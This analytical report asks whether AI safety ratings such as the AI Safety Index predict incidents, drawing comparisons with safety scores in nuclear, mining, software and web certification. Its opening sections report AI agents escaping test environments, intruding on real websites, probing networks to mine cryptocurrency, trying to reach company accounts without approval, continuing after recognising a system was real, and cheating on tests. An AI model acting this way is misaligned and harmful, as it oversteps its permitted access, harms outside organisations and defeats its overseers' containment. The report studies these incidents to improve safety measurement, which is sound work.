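The count of four depends on the definition. The Future of Life Institute describes an agent at Alibaba that probed internal networks during training, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Nothing in that account suggests the agent broke into another organisation, but a looser definition would include the incident. In November, Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* described 31 unapproved attempts by two of xAI's agents to reach a company's email, calendars and other accounts.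 The company's security gateway blocked them all.

Alibaba ranks sixth and xAI seventh, and whether to count each is a borderline decision. Counting Alibaba raises the chance of a group ranking at least this high by luck to 2 in 126 (1.6%). Counting both raises it to 4 in 84 (4.8%), six times the chance when neither is counted.

Nobody chose this test before seeing the results, either. An intrusion at each of the bottom four companies would have been just as striking, and counting that outcome too doubles the original chance to 1.6%. Someone could also have checked other kinds of incident. With 20 unrelated kinds, each affecting four companies, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one affected exactly the top four.

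### One testing firm

The calculation also treats the four cases as separate events, but most of them were connected. Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for security risks, ran the evaluations in which the Anthropic, Google and Meta models reached the internet. OpenAI has disclosed that a faulty Irregular environment also let its models out, in addition to the Hugging Face attack and an incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

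Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the disclosures after Anthropic's refer to the same underlying issue. In one test scenario, the name of a fictional company matched a real web domain, and some models attacked the real site. Irregular has an interest in presenting its failures as one mistake, and Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios. Still, all four developers had an incident partly because they had all hired Irregular. If none of the other five was a customer, a single fault could explain which developers had incidents.

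The Index also gives credit for outside testing before release, though incidents can happen during those tests. A developer that never commissions a cybersecurity test avoids that risk, but it will get a lower grade for risk assessment.

### Why known incidents rise with rank

Capability is one reason. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which a weaker model probably couldn't have done. The leading companies in the Index also build some of the most capable models, while DeepSeek, in eighth place, had no model in the top ten when the Institute chose its companies. Capability matters less for the main Irregular scenario because, according to Irregular, the real site lacked several common protections and most leading models could easily exploit it.

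The number of incidents also depends on how much a developer tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found intrusions in six, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of any intrusion, while one with as many runs as Anthropic would almost certainly have several. These figures are rough because four of the six runs used the same scenario and so weren't independent.

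A developer also has to notice an incident before it can report it. Anthropic searched its old logs only after OpenAI's announcement, and the two victims it had contacted by 30 July hadn't detected anything. Without that search, Anthropic might still have no known intrusions in 2026. A company that keeps poor logs, or never reads them, can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents.

A developer that learns of an incident then has to tell someone. Google learned of its case in late July but said nothing publicly until journalists asked in September. Yeni Şafak reports that Google explained its silence by saying the intrusions had caused no damage and resembled the work of ethical hackers who look for flaws. *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) reported in early August that Irregular had not disclosed how many customers the fault had affected. Irregular later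 wrote only that there were "a few".

Differences in detection and disclosure could produce the pattern by themselves. Suppose that all nine developers had an intrusion, and that the public has a 90% chance of learning about each one at the top four companies but only a 10% chance at the other five. The chance of hearing about exactly the top four is then

0.9⁴ × 0.9⁵ = 0.9⁹ = 39%.

The pattern is therefore poor evidence that highly rated developers are more dangerous. Their ratings didn't cause the intrusions of April and May, since the Index didn't come out until July. But the pattern doesn't support the ratings either. Good practices may have prevented other intrusions at these companies, but nobody can count those.

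The developers' responses to the intrusions may be better evidence of their maturity than the intrusions themselves. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review began and told the public a week later. Google waited about two months to do so, and Meta confirmed its case after a press report. These differences roughly match the Index's grades for information sharing, which are B+ for Anthropic, B- for Google DeepMind and D+ for Meta.

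The models' behaviour fits the ratings less well. Google says its model stopped each time it recognised that a system was real. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on, although a newer Anthropic research model did stop. This comparison is also weak because it relies on Google's own account.

### Other harms, other rankings

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed safety incidents for each company on its grading sheets. Many of these are allegations, and companies dispute some of them.

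| Company, in rank order | Main incidents on the sheet |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hackers used Claude in an espionage campaign; alleged involvement in a military strike on an Iranian school |
| OpenAI | Alleged advice to people who committed killings; lawsuits over a suicide and an overdose |
| Google DeepMind | Lawsuits over suicide and self-harm, mostly about another company's chatbot |
| Meta | Alleged access for minors to romantic and sexual chatbots |
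| Z.ai | Collected more data than users had authorised |
| Alibaba Cloud | Agent mined cryptocurrency during training |
| xAI | Mass production of sexualised images, including images of children |
| DeepSeek | Left a database of over a million records open to anyone |
| Mistral | Hackers stole source code and training data |

Every company has at least one entry, so having had an incident doesn't distinguish good developers from bad ones. The entries also differ in kind. Mistral was the victim of a theft, while xAI's product made the harmful material itself.

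How developers compare on incidents depends on the type of harm. The worst case of image abuse by far involved xAI, which is rated seventh for safety. Researchers estimated that its Grok model created about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI at first blamed users and later announced restrictions, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

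The lawsuits over suicide and self-harm on the sheets concern OpenAI and Google, which are in second and third place. Both run chatbots with very many users, which probably brings them more claims. The count also depends on who is considered the developer. Google has one such lawsuit about its own chatbot, Gemini, and five settled ones about Character.AI, which Google describes as a separate company, so a researcher could reasonably give Google one case or six.

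Choosing data security incidents would give the opposite of the 1 in 126 result. DeepSeek and Mistral each have one on their sheets, and in November 2026 Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reported that xAI's app-building tool had exposed material from thousands of users, including the company's own. These are the three lowest-ranked companies, and the probability of getting exactly those three by chance is 1 in 84. A proper search would probably find leaks at higher-ranked developers too, so this result is no better than the first. Both come from choosing a category after seeing which companies are in it.

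### How incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. According to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), members of the public submit cases, and each entry combines a description of the incident with several linked news reports. The database held 874 incidents in January 2025. An incident that no journalist has covered is unlikely to be included, so the collection over-represents well-known companies and newsworthy harms.

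Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use language models to sort cases from this database by type and severity. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that the models sometimes invent details. According to an older page of the *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI accounted for 14% of the incidents linked to the ten most frequently reported developers, and Meta for 10%. OpenAI's numbers rose sharply in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, which suggests that they partly reflect how many people use its products.

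The developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents. If company A has 20 known incidents, company B has 10, and another 30 incidents have no known developer, those 30 could easily reverse the order. Incidents with no known developer are probably not a random sample. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model privately may leave no trace of who built it, whereas a screenshot from a popular chatbot usually identifies the product.

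Totals also depend on who collects them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls these counts severe underestimates. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the monitor counted more than 500 incidents and hazards a month by late 2023 and 844 in one month of early 2024, more than three times Stanford's count for all of 2024.

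None of these counts adjusts for how much people use AI. Stanford's figure grew about 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025. If people had used AI ten times as much in 2025 as in 2023, incidents per use would have fallen by about three-quarters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares incidents with usage across the industry and finds that usage is growing substantially faster. The finding holds under many different assumptions, but both measures are crude. The incident measure mixes actual harms with blocked attempts at misuse and with lawsuits, while the usage measure combines numbers of users, amounts of text processed and spending. Comparing developers would require both measures for each company.

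### When incidents become part of the score

The July 2026 edition of the Index was the first with an indicator for major safety incidents and companies' responses to them. Reviewers could therefore lower a company's grade because of an incident, so comparing grades with those same incidents would show a relationship that the reviewers had created. Even a correlation with later incidents might only show that companies with past incidents tend to have more of them. A list of past incidents might predict later ones just as well, without any assessment of the company's practices.

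The new indicator is one of nine in the domain for current harms, so with equal weights it would make up about 2% of the overall score. But the Future of Life Institute reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies that had done well on benchmarks.

A researcher could avoid most of this problem by leaving out the whole domain. If the Institute rounds domain scores down as well as overall ones, the top four developers would keep their places. xAI would score between 0.64 and 0.78, about level with Z.ai and Alibaba instead of clearly behind them, and DeepSeek and Mistral might swap places. Incidents could still affect the remaining scores, because a reviewer who has read about Grok's images may also judge xAI's governance more harshly.

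Including incidents still makes sense if the Index is meant to describe how companies behave now, because how a company responds to a failure is part of its safety practice. The Institute could publish a second total that excludes the current harms domain for anyone who wants to test whether the grades predict anything.

### Designing a fair test

For a fair test, researchers would take one edition of a rating, remove anything based on incidents, and publish the remaining scores with a date. They would then count only events that happened after that date, whenever they came to light. In 2026, about three months passed between Anthropic's first intrusion and its disclosure, and about four months passed at Google. Researchers studying twelve months of events should therefore probably wait another six months before the final count.

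The researchers also need to define an incident in advance. The definition "an agent gains access to a system that belongs to someone else, without the owner's permission" would cover the four cases of 2026 but exclude xAI's blocked attempts. They must also decide how to count incidents. Anthropic grouped six runs into three incidents. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or 700, and Tom's Guide reports that the company later notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected. People who don't know the ratings should decide borderline cases.

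To compare incident counts fairly, every developer would need the same duty to look for incidents and report them. A duty to report only known incidents would reward companies that don't look. *The Watchtower Imperative* names high legal thresholds for reporting as one reason for undercounting, so existing laws may not be enough. An outside assessor could instead search a random sample of each developer's logs. The samples would have to be large, because Irregular puts the frequency of the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even at 1 in 10,000, an assessor would need to check about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

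Incident counts also need to be adjusted for exposure. A good measure would be intrusions per run in which a model could reach the internet, or incidents per hour of operation for customers' agents. At Anthropic's rate, intrusions are so rare that if one developer's true rate were half the other's, each would need about a million runs to give researchers a four in five chance of detecting the difference.

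Another way to equalise exposure is to give every model the same test. Whitehead reports such results from Gray Swan's tracker, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google DeepMind ranks far above xAI in the Index, but its model cheated more often. However, two other Google models came first in resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Such tests remove differences in usage and disclosure, but they don't measure real incidents.

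The last difficulty is that there are only nine companies to compare. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, which means a typical company's places in the safety and incident rankings can differ by only about two. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be quite useful to an insurer, a study of nine companies would have only about a one in five chance of finding a significant result. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 30 companies, which is more than the number of leading AI developers.

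Repeating the test every year would help, but only to a limited extent, because the same companies would appear each time. Researchers might learn more by testing individual practices. Anthropic thinks checking every route to the internet before an evaluation and monitoring the logs in real time would have made its incidents less likely. Each developer runs many test environments, so a study could compare intrusions per run in environments with and without these precautions, and it wouldn't need an overall score for any company.

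## Have maturity scores predicted accidents in other industries?

Some safety scores have predicted accidents, but usually only weakly. Researchers have compared scores with problems at dozens of nuclear plants and hundreds of hospitals, far more than the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. Better scores often go with somewhat fewer problems, but some scores had no visible connection with accidents, and websites with one well-known seal of approval were worse than websites without it.

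### Why the score has to come first

Suppose 100 factories are equally careful, and 20 of them have a serious accident in the same year through bad luck. A researcher then asks workers at all 100 how seriously their managers take safety. Workers at the 20 unlucky factories have just seen a colleague get hurt, so many give low marks. The researcher will find that factories with low marks had more accidents, but the marks don't help predict which factories will have one next year.

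The bias can also run the other way. After an accident, a factory may hire safety staff and rewrite its procedures, and then do well in an audit despite its bad record. To show that a score predicts accidents, researchers have to measure the score first and count only the accidents that happen afterwards.

Many studies of workplace safety measure safety climate, which is employees' view of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled earlier studies and separated those that measured climate first from those that counted injuries first. In the 11 studies of work groups or whole sites that measured climate first, the correlation between climate and injuries was −0.24, so groups with a better climate had somewhat fewer injuries afterwards. In the 10 studies that counted injuries first, it was −0.29.

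Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries predict safety climate better than safety climate predicts injuries, but the margins of error of the two estimates overlap almost completely. Clarke's earlier pooled analysis, from 2006, found the opposite, with a correlation of about −0.33 when climate was measured first and −0.22 when injuries were. However, it mixed individual workers' views with those of groups. Both effects may well be real and similar in size.

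A correlation of −0.24 is modest. Its square, about 6%, is the share of the variation in injuries that goes with variation in climate. The relationship also differed a lot between workplaces, and in some a good climate may have made no difference. It was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because workplaces change after the survey. The most dependable predictor was how committed to safety staff thought their managers were, with a correlation of −0.30.

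Some surveys overstated the link between safety climate and injuries because they also asked how dangerous the job is. In group-level studies that counted injuries before surveying workers, answers to these questions correlated with injuries at −0.47, compared with −0.29 for safety climate overall. Offshore drilling is dangerous even under excellent managers, so these questions partly measure the work itself.

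Few studies have measured safety climate first and counted injuries afterwards, which is the order needed to test prediction. For individual workers' views of safety climate, Beus and colleagues found 32 results from research that counted injuries first and only one from research that measured climate first.

### Nuclear plants one year later

The nuclear industry provides one of the better forward-looking tests. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, analysed a survey from the summer of 2010 that covered 63 sites, or 97% of those in operation. At each site, a random sample of staff said how far they agreed with statements such as one that nuclear safety takes priority over production. The researchers compared each site's average with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in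 2011. These are some of the correlations:

| Measure (higher is worse) | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Safety concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 |
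| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better survey results did significantly better on seven of the 11 measures in 2011. If survey results were unrelated to performance, about one test in twenty would be significant by chance, so chance is very unlikely to explain seven, even though some of the measures overlap. The accident rate wasn't among the seven, but its correlation with survey results fell just short of the roughly 0.25 needed for significance with 63 sites.

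Measuring the score first doesn't rule out every other explanation. A site with many shutdowns in 2010 may have had gloomy staff that summer and more shutdowns in 2011, simply because its equipment was old. To check this, a researcher would remove the part of the 2011 correlation that 2010 performance can explain. Morrow and colleagues don't report how closely the two years' shutdown rates were related, but if their correlation was 0.6, the survey's remaining correlation with shutdowns in 2011 would be

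(−0.27 + 0.37 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.37²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = −0.06,

which is almost nothing. The same assumption would only reduce the correlation for chemical impurities from −0.45 to −0.37, so that result is harder to explain away.

There are too few nuclear accidents to study, so the researchers used 11 warning signs instead, including shutdowns, impurities and inspection findings. Some of these depend on inspectors' judgement.

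Other studies that followed organisations over time were less encouraging. Morrow and colleagues describe one in which safe behaviour predicted the next year's accidents but safety climate didn't, and another that was inconclusive because it covered only 13 oil and gas installations. An earlier review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found more evidence that management affects safety at chemical plants than at nuclear ones.

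### Process maturity and software defects

Researchers have tested a maturity scale more directly in software engineering. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from a major IT company and found that those made at higher levels of the Capability Maturity Model had higher quality. The extra procedures took effort, but developers saved more by having fewer defects to fix, so they finished sooner and with less work overall.

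All 30 products came from one company, so the result may not hold elsewhere. A company that climbs the maturity scale over several years may also buy better tools and hire better programmers. Harter and Slaughter analysed products from one division of an IT company over 12 years, which gives more data but also more time for such changes. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, an earlier study by Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, also found that better processes led to higher quality. The three studies come from much the same researchers and possibly the same company, so they confirm one another less than studies by three separate teams would.

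Defects are also different from accidents, because most defects never hurt anyone and a program with very few defects can still cause harm while working as designed.

### Safety stars in South Africa

In South Africa, auditors have given mines and factories star ratings for the quality of their safety management. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety…*, recounts that in 1988 Eisner and Leger found no correlation between a mine's stars and its accident rate. But most mines had four or five stars by then, so the ratings did little to distinguish one mine from another. Hedlund thinks the result doesn't prove the stars useless, because with so little variation in the ratings, a real connection could easily have gone unnoticed.

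A second paper, Eisner and Leger's *Safety in South African mines* (1988), questioned the accident figures themselves. It found that injury rates had fallen rapidly over the previous decade while death rates had stayed the same. Eisner and Leger saw no evidence that the mines had become safer. A mine can leave a broken finger out of its records much more easily than a death. According to Hedlund, Eisner and Leger suspected that the star scheme had encouraged mines to report fewer injuries.

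In *Discussion*, Wagner (1988) objected that the paper portrayed the industry as caring little about its workers and could leave a casual reader suspecting deliberate misinformation. A later public inquiry sided more with the critics of the ratings. It noted that very large disasters had continued at highly rated mines and found no basis for encouraging the use of such rating systems.

Hedlund's own study of factories is more favourable. The National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) gave a factory five stars if it scored at least 91% in an audit and had no more than one disabling incident per 200,000 hours of work, or about 100 workers' hours in a year. Hedlund surveyed manufacturers that had received stars between 1997 and 1999 and got 234 usable replies. These are the yearly rates per 10,000 workers:

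| NOSA rating | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars or fewer | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| Four stars | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Five stars | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| Elite award above five stars | 0 | 2.43 |
| All South African manufacturing | 1.28 | 18.15 |

At the national rates, the companies in the survey would have had about 419 permanently disabling injuries and 38 deaths. They reported 107 such injuries and 29 deaths. The difference in injuries is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in deaths could be.

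Hedlund calls the stars a sound but imperfect predictor of injuries. That seems generous, because NOSA's formula already included a factory's incidents over the previous year, and Hedlund compared stars with injuries from the same three years, so the study partly compares injuries with injuries. The elite award was also open only to companies without a fatal injury, and companies that stopped meeting the conditions lost it, so the zero in the table is partly a result of the award's rules. The remaining companies had 29 deaths, compared with 31.7 expected at the national rate. That comparison is a little unfair to NOSA, because an elite company that had a death would drop into a lower group.

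Voluntary audits also let companies choose when to be audited. NOSA's auditors asked about the previous 365 days, and one safety officer hid the deaths of two contractors from them by letting the company's rating lapse. About a quarter of the companies didn't rule out being able to hide a sensitive problem from an auditor. Those that said they could had worse attitudes to safety, but their star ratings weren't significantly lower. Hedlund points out that the companies paid the auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to stay on good terms with them.

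### Cybersecurity ratings and hospital breaches

Cybersecurity ratings avoid this problem because the rater needs no help from the company. Bitsight, a commercial rating firm, looks for signs anyone can see over the internet, such as infected computers sending spam. Healthcare IT News' *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings* describes a study by Sung Choi and M. Eric Johnson that compared Bitsight's ratings of 594 hospitals with US government records of data breaches, covering about six years per hospital on average. The study found that hospitals with low ratings were more likely to have a breach.

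Choi and Johnson put a low-rated hospital's chance of a breach at 14% to 33% a year. Burton's *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*, Bitsight's account of the same study, reports a much higher range of 38.3% to 49.4% for hospitals with scores of 400 or lower. It isn't clear why the two ranges differ. Either would be more useful to a buyer alongside the equivalent figure for well-rated hospitals, which would show whether their risk is lower.

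Bitsight's own published research found that companies with a grade of B or lower for infected computers were more than twice as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach. Bitsight sells ratings, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the academic study found a relationship in the same direction.

An infected computer may be an early sign of a later breach or part of one already under way, and the rating gives a useful warning only in the first case. An organisation's size can also link infections to breaches, because a large hospital has more computers to infect and more records to lose.

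### Why worse websites sought a seal of approval

A website could apply to TRUSTe, a certification company, for a seal showing that it met certain privacy standards. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) examined more than 500,000 popular websites and classed 5.4% of those with the seal as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for the sites' popularity and, roughly, for their type.

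The explanation is adverse selection, which means that the applicants with the most to gain from a certificate are the ones who deserve it least. Customers already trust a famous shop, so a seal adds little to its sales. A dubious site may gain many customers by showing the same seal they have seen on honest sites. Suppose there are 10,000 honest websites and 250 dishonest ones, so that 2.4% are dishonest. If 10% of the honest sites apply for a seal and 24% of the dishonest ones do, the issuer gets 1,000 honest applicants and 60 dishonest ones, and the dishonest share is

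60 / 1,060 = 5.7%.

An issuer that approved every applicant would therefore certify a group with more than twice the share of dishonest sites found among websites in general. To bring that share down to the average of 2.4%, it would have to catch 35 of the 60 dishonest applicants and reject no honest ones. It may have little incentive to try hard. Edelman noted in 2006 that issuers earned money for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away.

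TRUSTe replied that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn the seal, and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. This doesn't answer the objection, because the number of rejections matters less than who gets rejected. In the example, a 12% rejection rate would turn away 127 applicants, enough to exclude all 60 dishonest sites. But if the issuer rejected 12% of honest and dishonest sites alike, 5.7% of the certified sites would still be dishonest.

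TRUSTe has a better defence, which is that its seal covered how a site used personal information, while Edelman's measure of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, whose robots checked websites for safety more generally. A site could presumably pass one test and fail the other. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. However, in Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, a competing seal with somewhat stricter rules, BBBOnline, did better than TRUSTe, which suggests that stricter checks can overcome the problem.

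*Rating the Ratings* (Robert Daines, Ian Gow and David Larcker, 2010) compared commercial ratings of how well companies are governed, which investors use, with later outcomes such as corrections to published accounts, shareholder lawsuits and financial performance. The ratings did not predict these outcomes nearly well enough to support the rating firms' claims. Selection can't explain this poor result, because companies don't have to apply to be rated. Many things besides governance affect a company's profits, but good governance should prevent problems such as corrected accounts and lawsuits.

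### What the more successful scores had in common

| Score | Evidence behind it | Past incidents included? | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maturity | Working practices | No | 30 products, one company | Higher quality at higher levels |
| Nuclear safety culture | Staff survey | Only through staff opinion | 63 sites | Better on 7 of 11 measures a year later |
| Group safety climate | Staff surveys | Only through staff opinion | 11 studies | Somewhat fewer later injuries |
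| NOSA factory stars | Audits and injury records | Yes | 234 companies | Far fewer disabling injuries; deaths unclear |
| Bitsight hospital ratings | Signs visible over the internet | Partly, through infections | 594 hospitals | More breaches at low ratings |
| TRUSTe seal | Privacy policies and practices | No | Over 500,000 websites | Sites with the seal were worse |

The scores that predicted accidents better mostly drew on what staff experienced or what raters could see. Documents alone seem to be weaker evidence. Hedlund describes a fatal accident at a Swedish plant soon after the certification company DNV had approved its management system. DNV said it had certified only that the system existed, and had not checked whether anyone used it. But site inspections can fail too. In 2012, a fire killed at least 262 workers at a textile factory in Karachi that had locked emergency exits. Three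 weeks earlier, the factory had received a prestigious certificate for working conditions, including safety.

Past incidents can improve a forecast in two ways. A rater can include them in the score, as NOSA did, but an accurate forecast is then weak evidence that the rater judged the company's practices well. A rater can also use past incidents to calibrate the score, by finding which practices went with fewer incidents and giving those practices more weight. The rater then needs to test the new weights on later incidents. Bitsight's finding about infected computers is a step toward this kind of calibration.

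A large sample shows more clearly whether a score works, but it doesn't improve the score. Data from half a million websites produced a clear result that was unfavorable to TRUSTe. The evidence on South African mines was ambiguous because nearly all of the mines had similar ratings.

Payment by the rated company is a warning sign, but the rating may still track safety. Both TRUSTe and NOSA took money from the organisations they assessed, yet NOSA's customers had far fewer disabling injuries than other manufacturers. The nuclear survey wasn't independent of the industry, since it belonged to an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But no plant was buying a certificate from it, and staff had less reason than a paid auditor to flatter the company they were rating.

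### How the AI ratings compare

AI ratings do best at avoiding selection bias. The Future of Life Institute grades companies whether or not they want a grade, so a careless developer can't stay out of the AI Safety Index or let its grade lapse after an accident. SaferAI can rate only companies with a published framework, but they don't have to apply. Adverse selection is a bigger risk for voluntary certificates and private assessments. A developer with a poor reputation has more to gain from a certificate, although one that invites METR to question its staff may well be more careful than average. Illinois's law will require large developers to be audited from 2028.

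The evidence behind the ratings is less promising, because SaferAI scores only documents and the Index relies heavily on what companies disclose. Standard tests of released models are closest to Bitsight's method, since outsiders can run them without a developer's help, but they don't assess the company.

No AI rating uses a staff survey like the nuclear one, so the ratings lack the measure with the best evidence of predicting later accidents in other industries: whether employees think their managers are committed to safety. The nuclear study averaged 46 respondents per site, so a similar survey of the nine companies in the Index would need only about 410 answers. The difficulty would be getting a random sample, which the nuclear researchers did with staff lists from the plants and the support of senior managers.

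None of the AI raters seems to have calibrated its weights on incidents, and doing so now would be difficult. SaferAI, for example, rates 12 companies on 65 criteria. With so many more weights than companies, a statistician could probably fit almost any past record of incidents perfectly, but the fitted weights might still be useless for predicting the next incident.

The small number of AI companies also makes it hard to test whether ratings predict incidents. If AI ratings were as closely related to later incidents as safety climate is to later injuries, researchers would need about 130 companies for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. The nuclear study, which compared sites instead of companies, had only 63 sites.

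AI developers also change faster than most factories or power plants. In the 11 studies that measured safety climate before injuries, researchers counted injuries over about nine months on average, and the link between the two weakened over longer periods. Anthropic put two versions of its safety policy into effect between February and July 2026, and companies often release several models in a year. A rating could be out of date before researchers have counted enough incidents to test it.

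Severity is the hardest difference to overcome. Many people want AI ratings to indicate the risk of catastrophe, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to test the ratings against. A rating that predicts smaller incidents may not predict catastrophes. In Hedlund's survey, disabling injuries were 74% below the number expected from national rates, but deaths were only 23% below their expected number. In the South African mines, recorded injuries fell for a decade while the death rate stayed flat.
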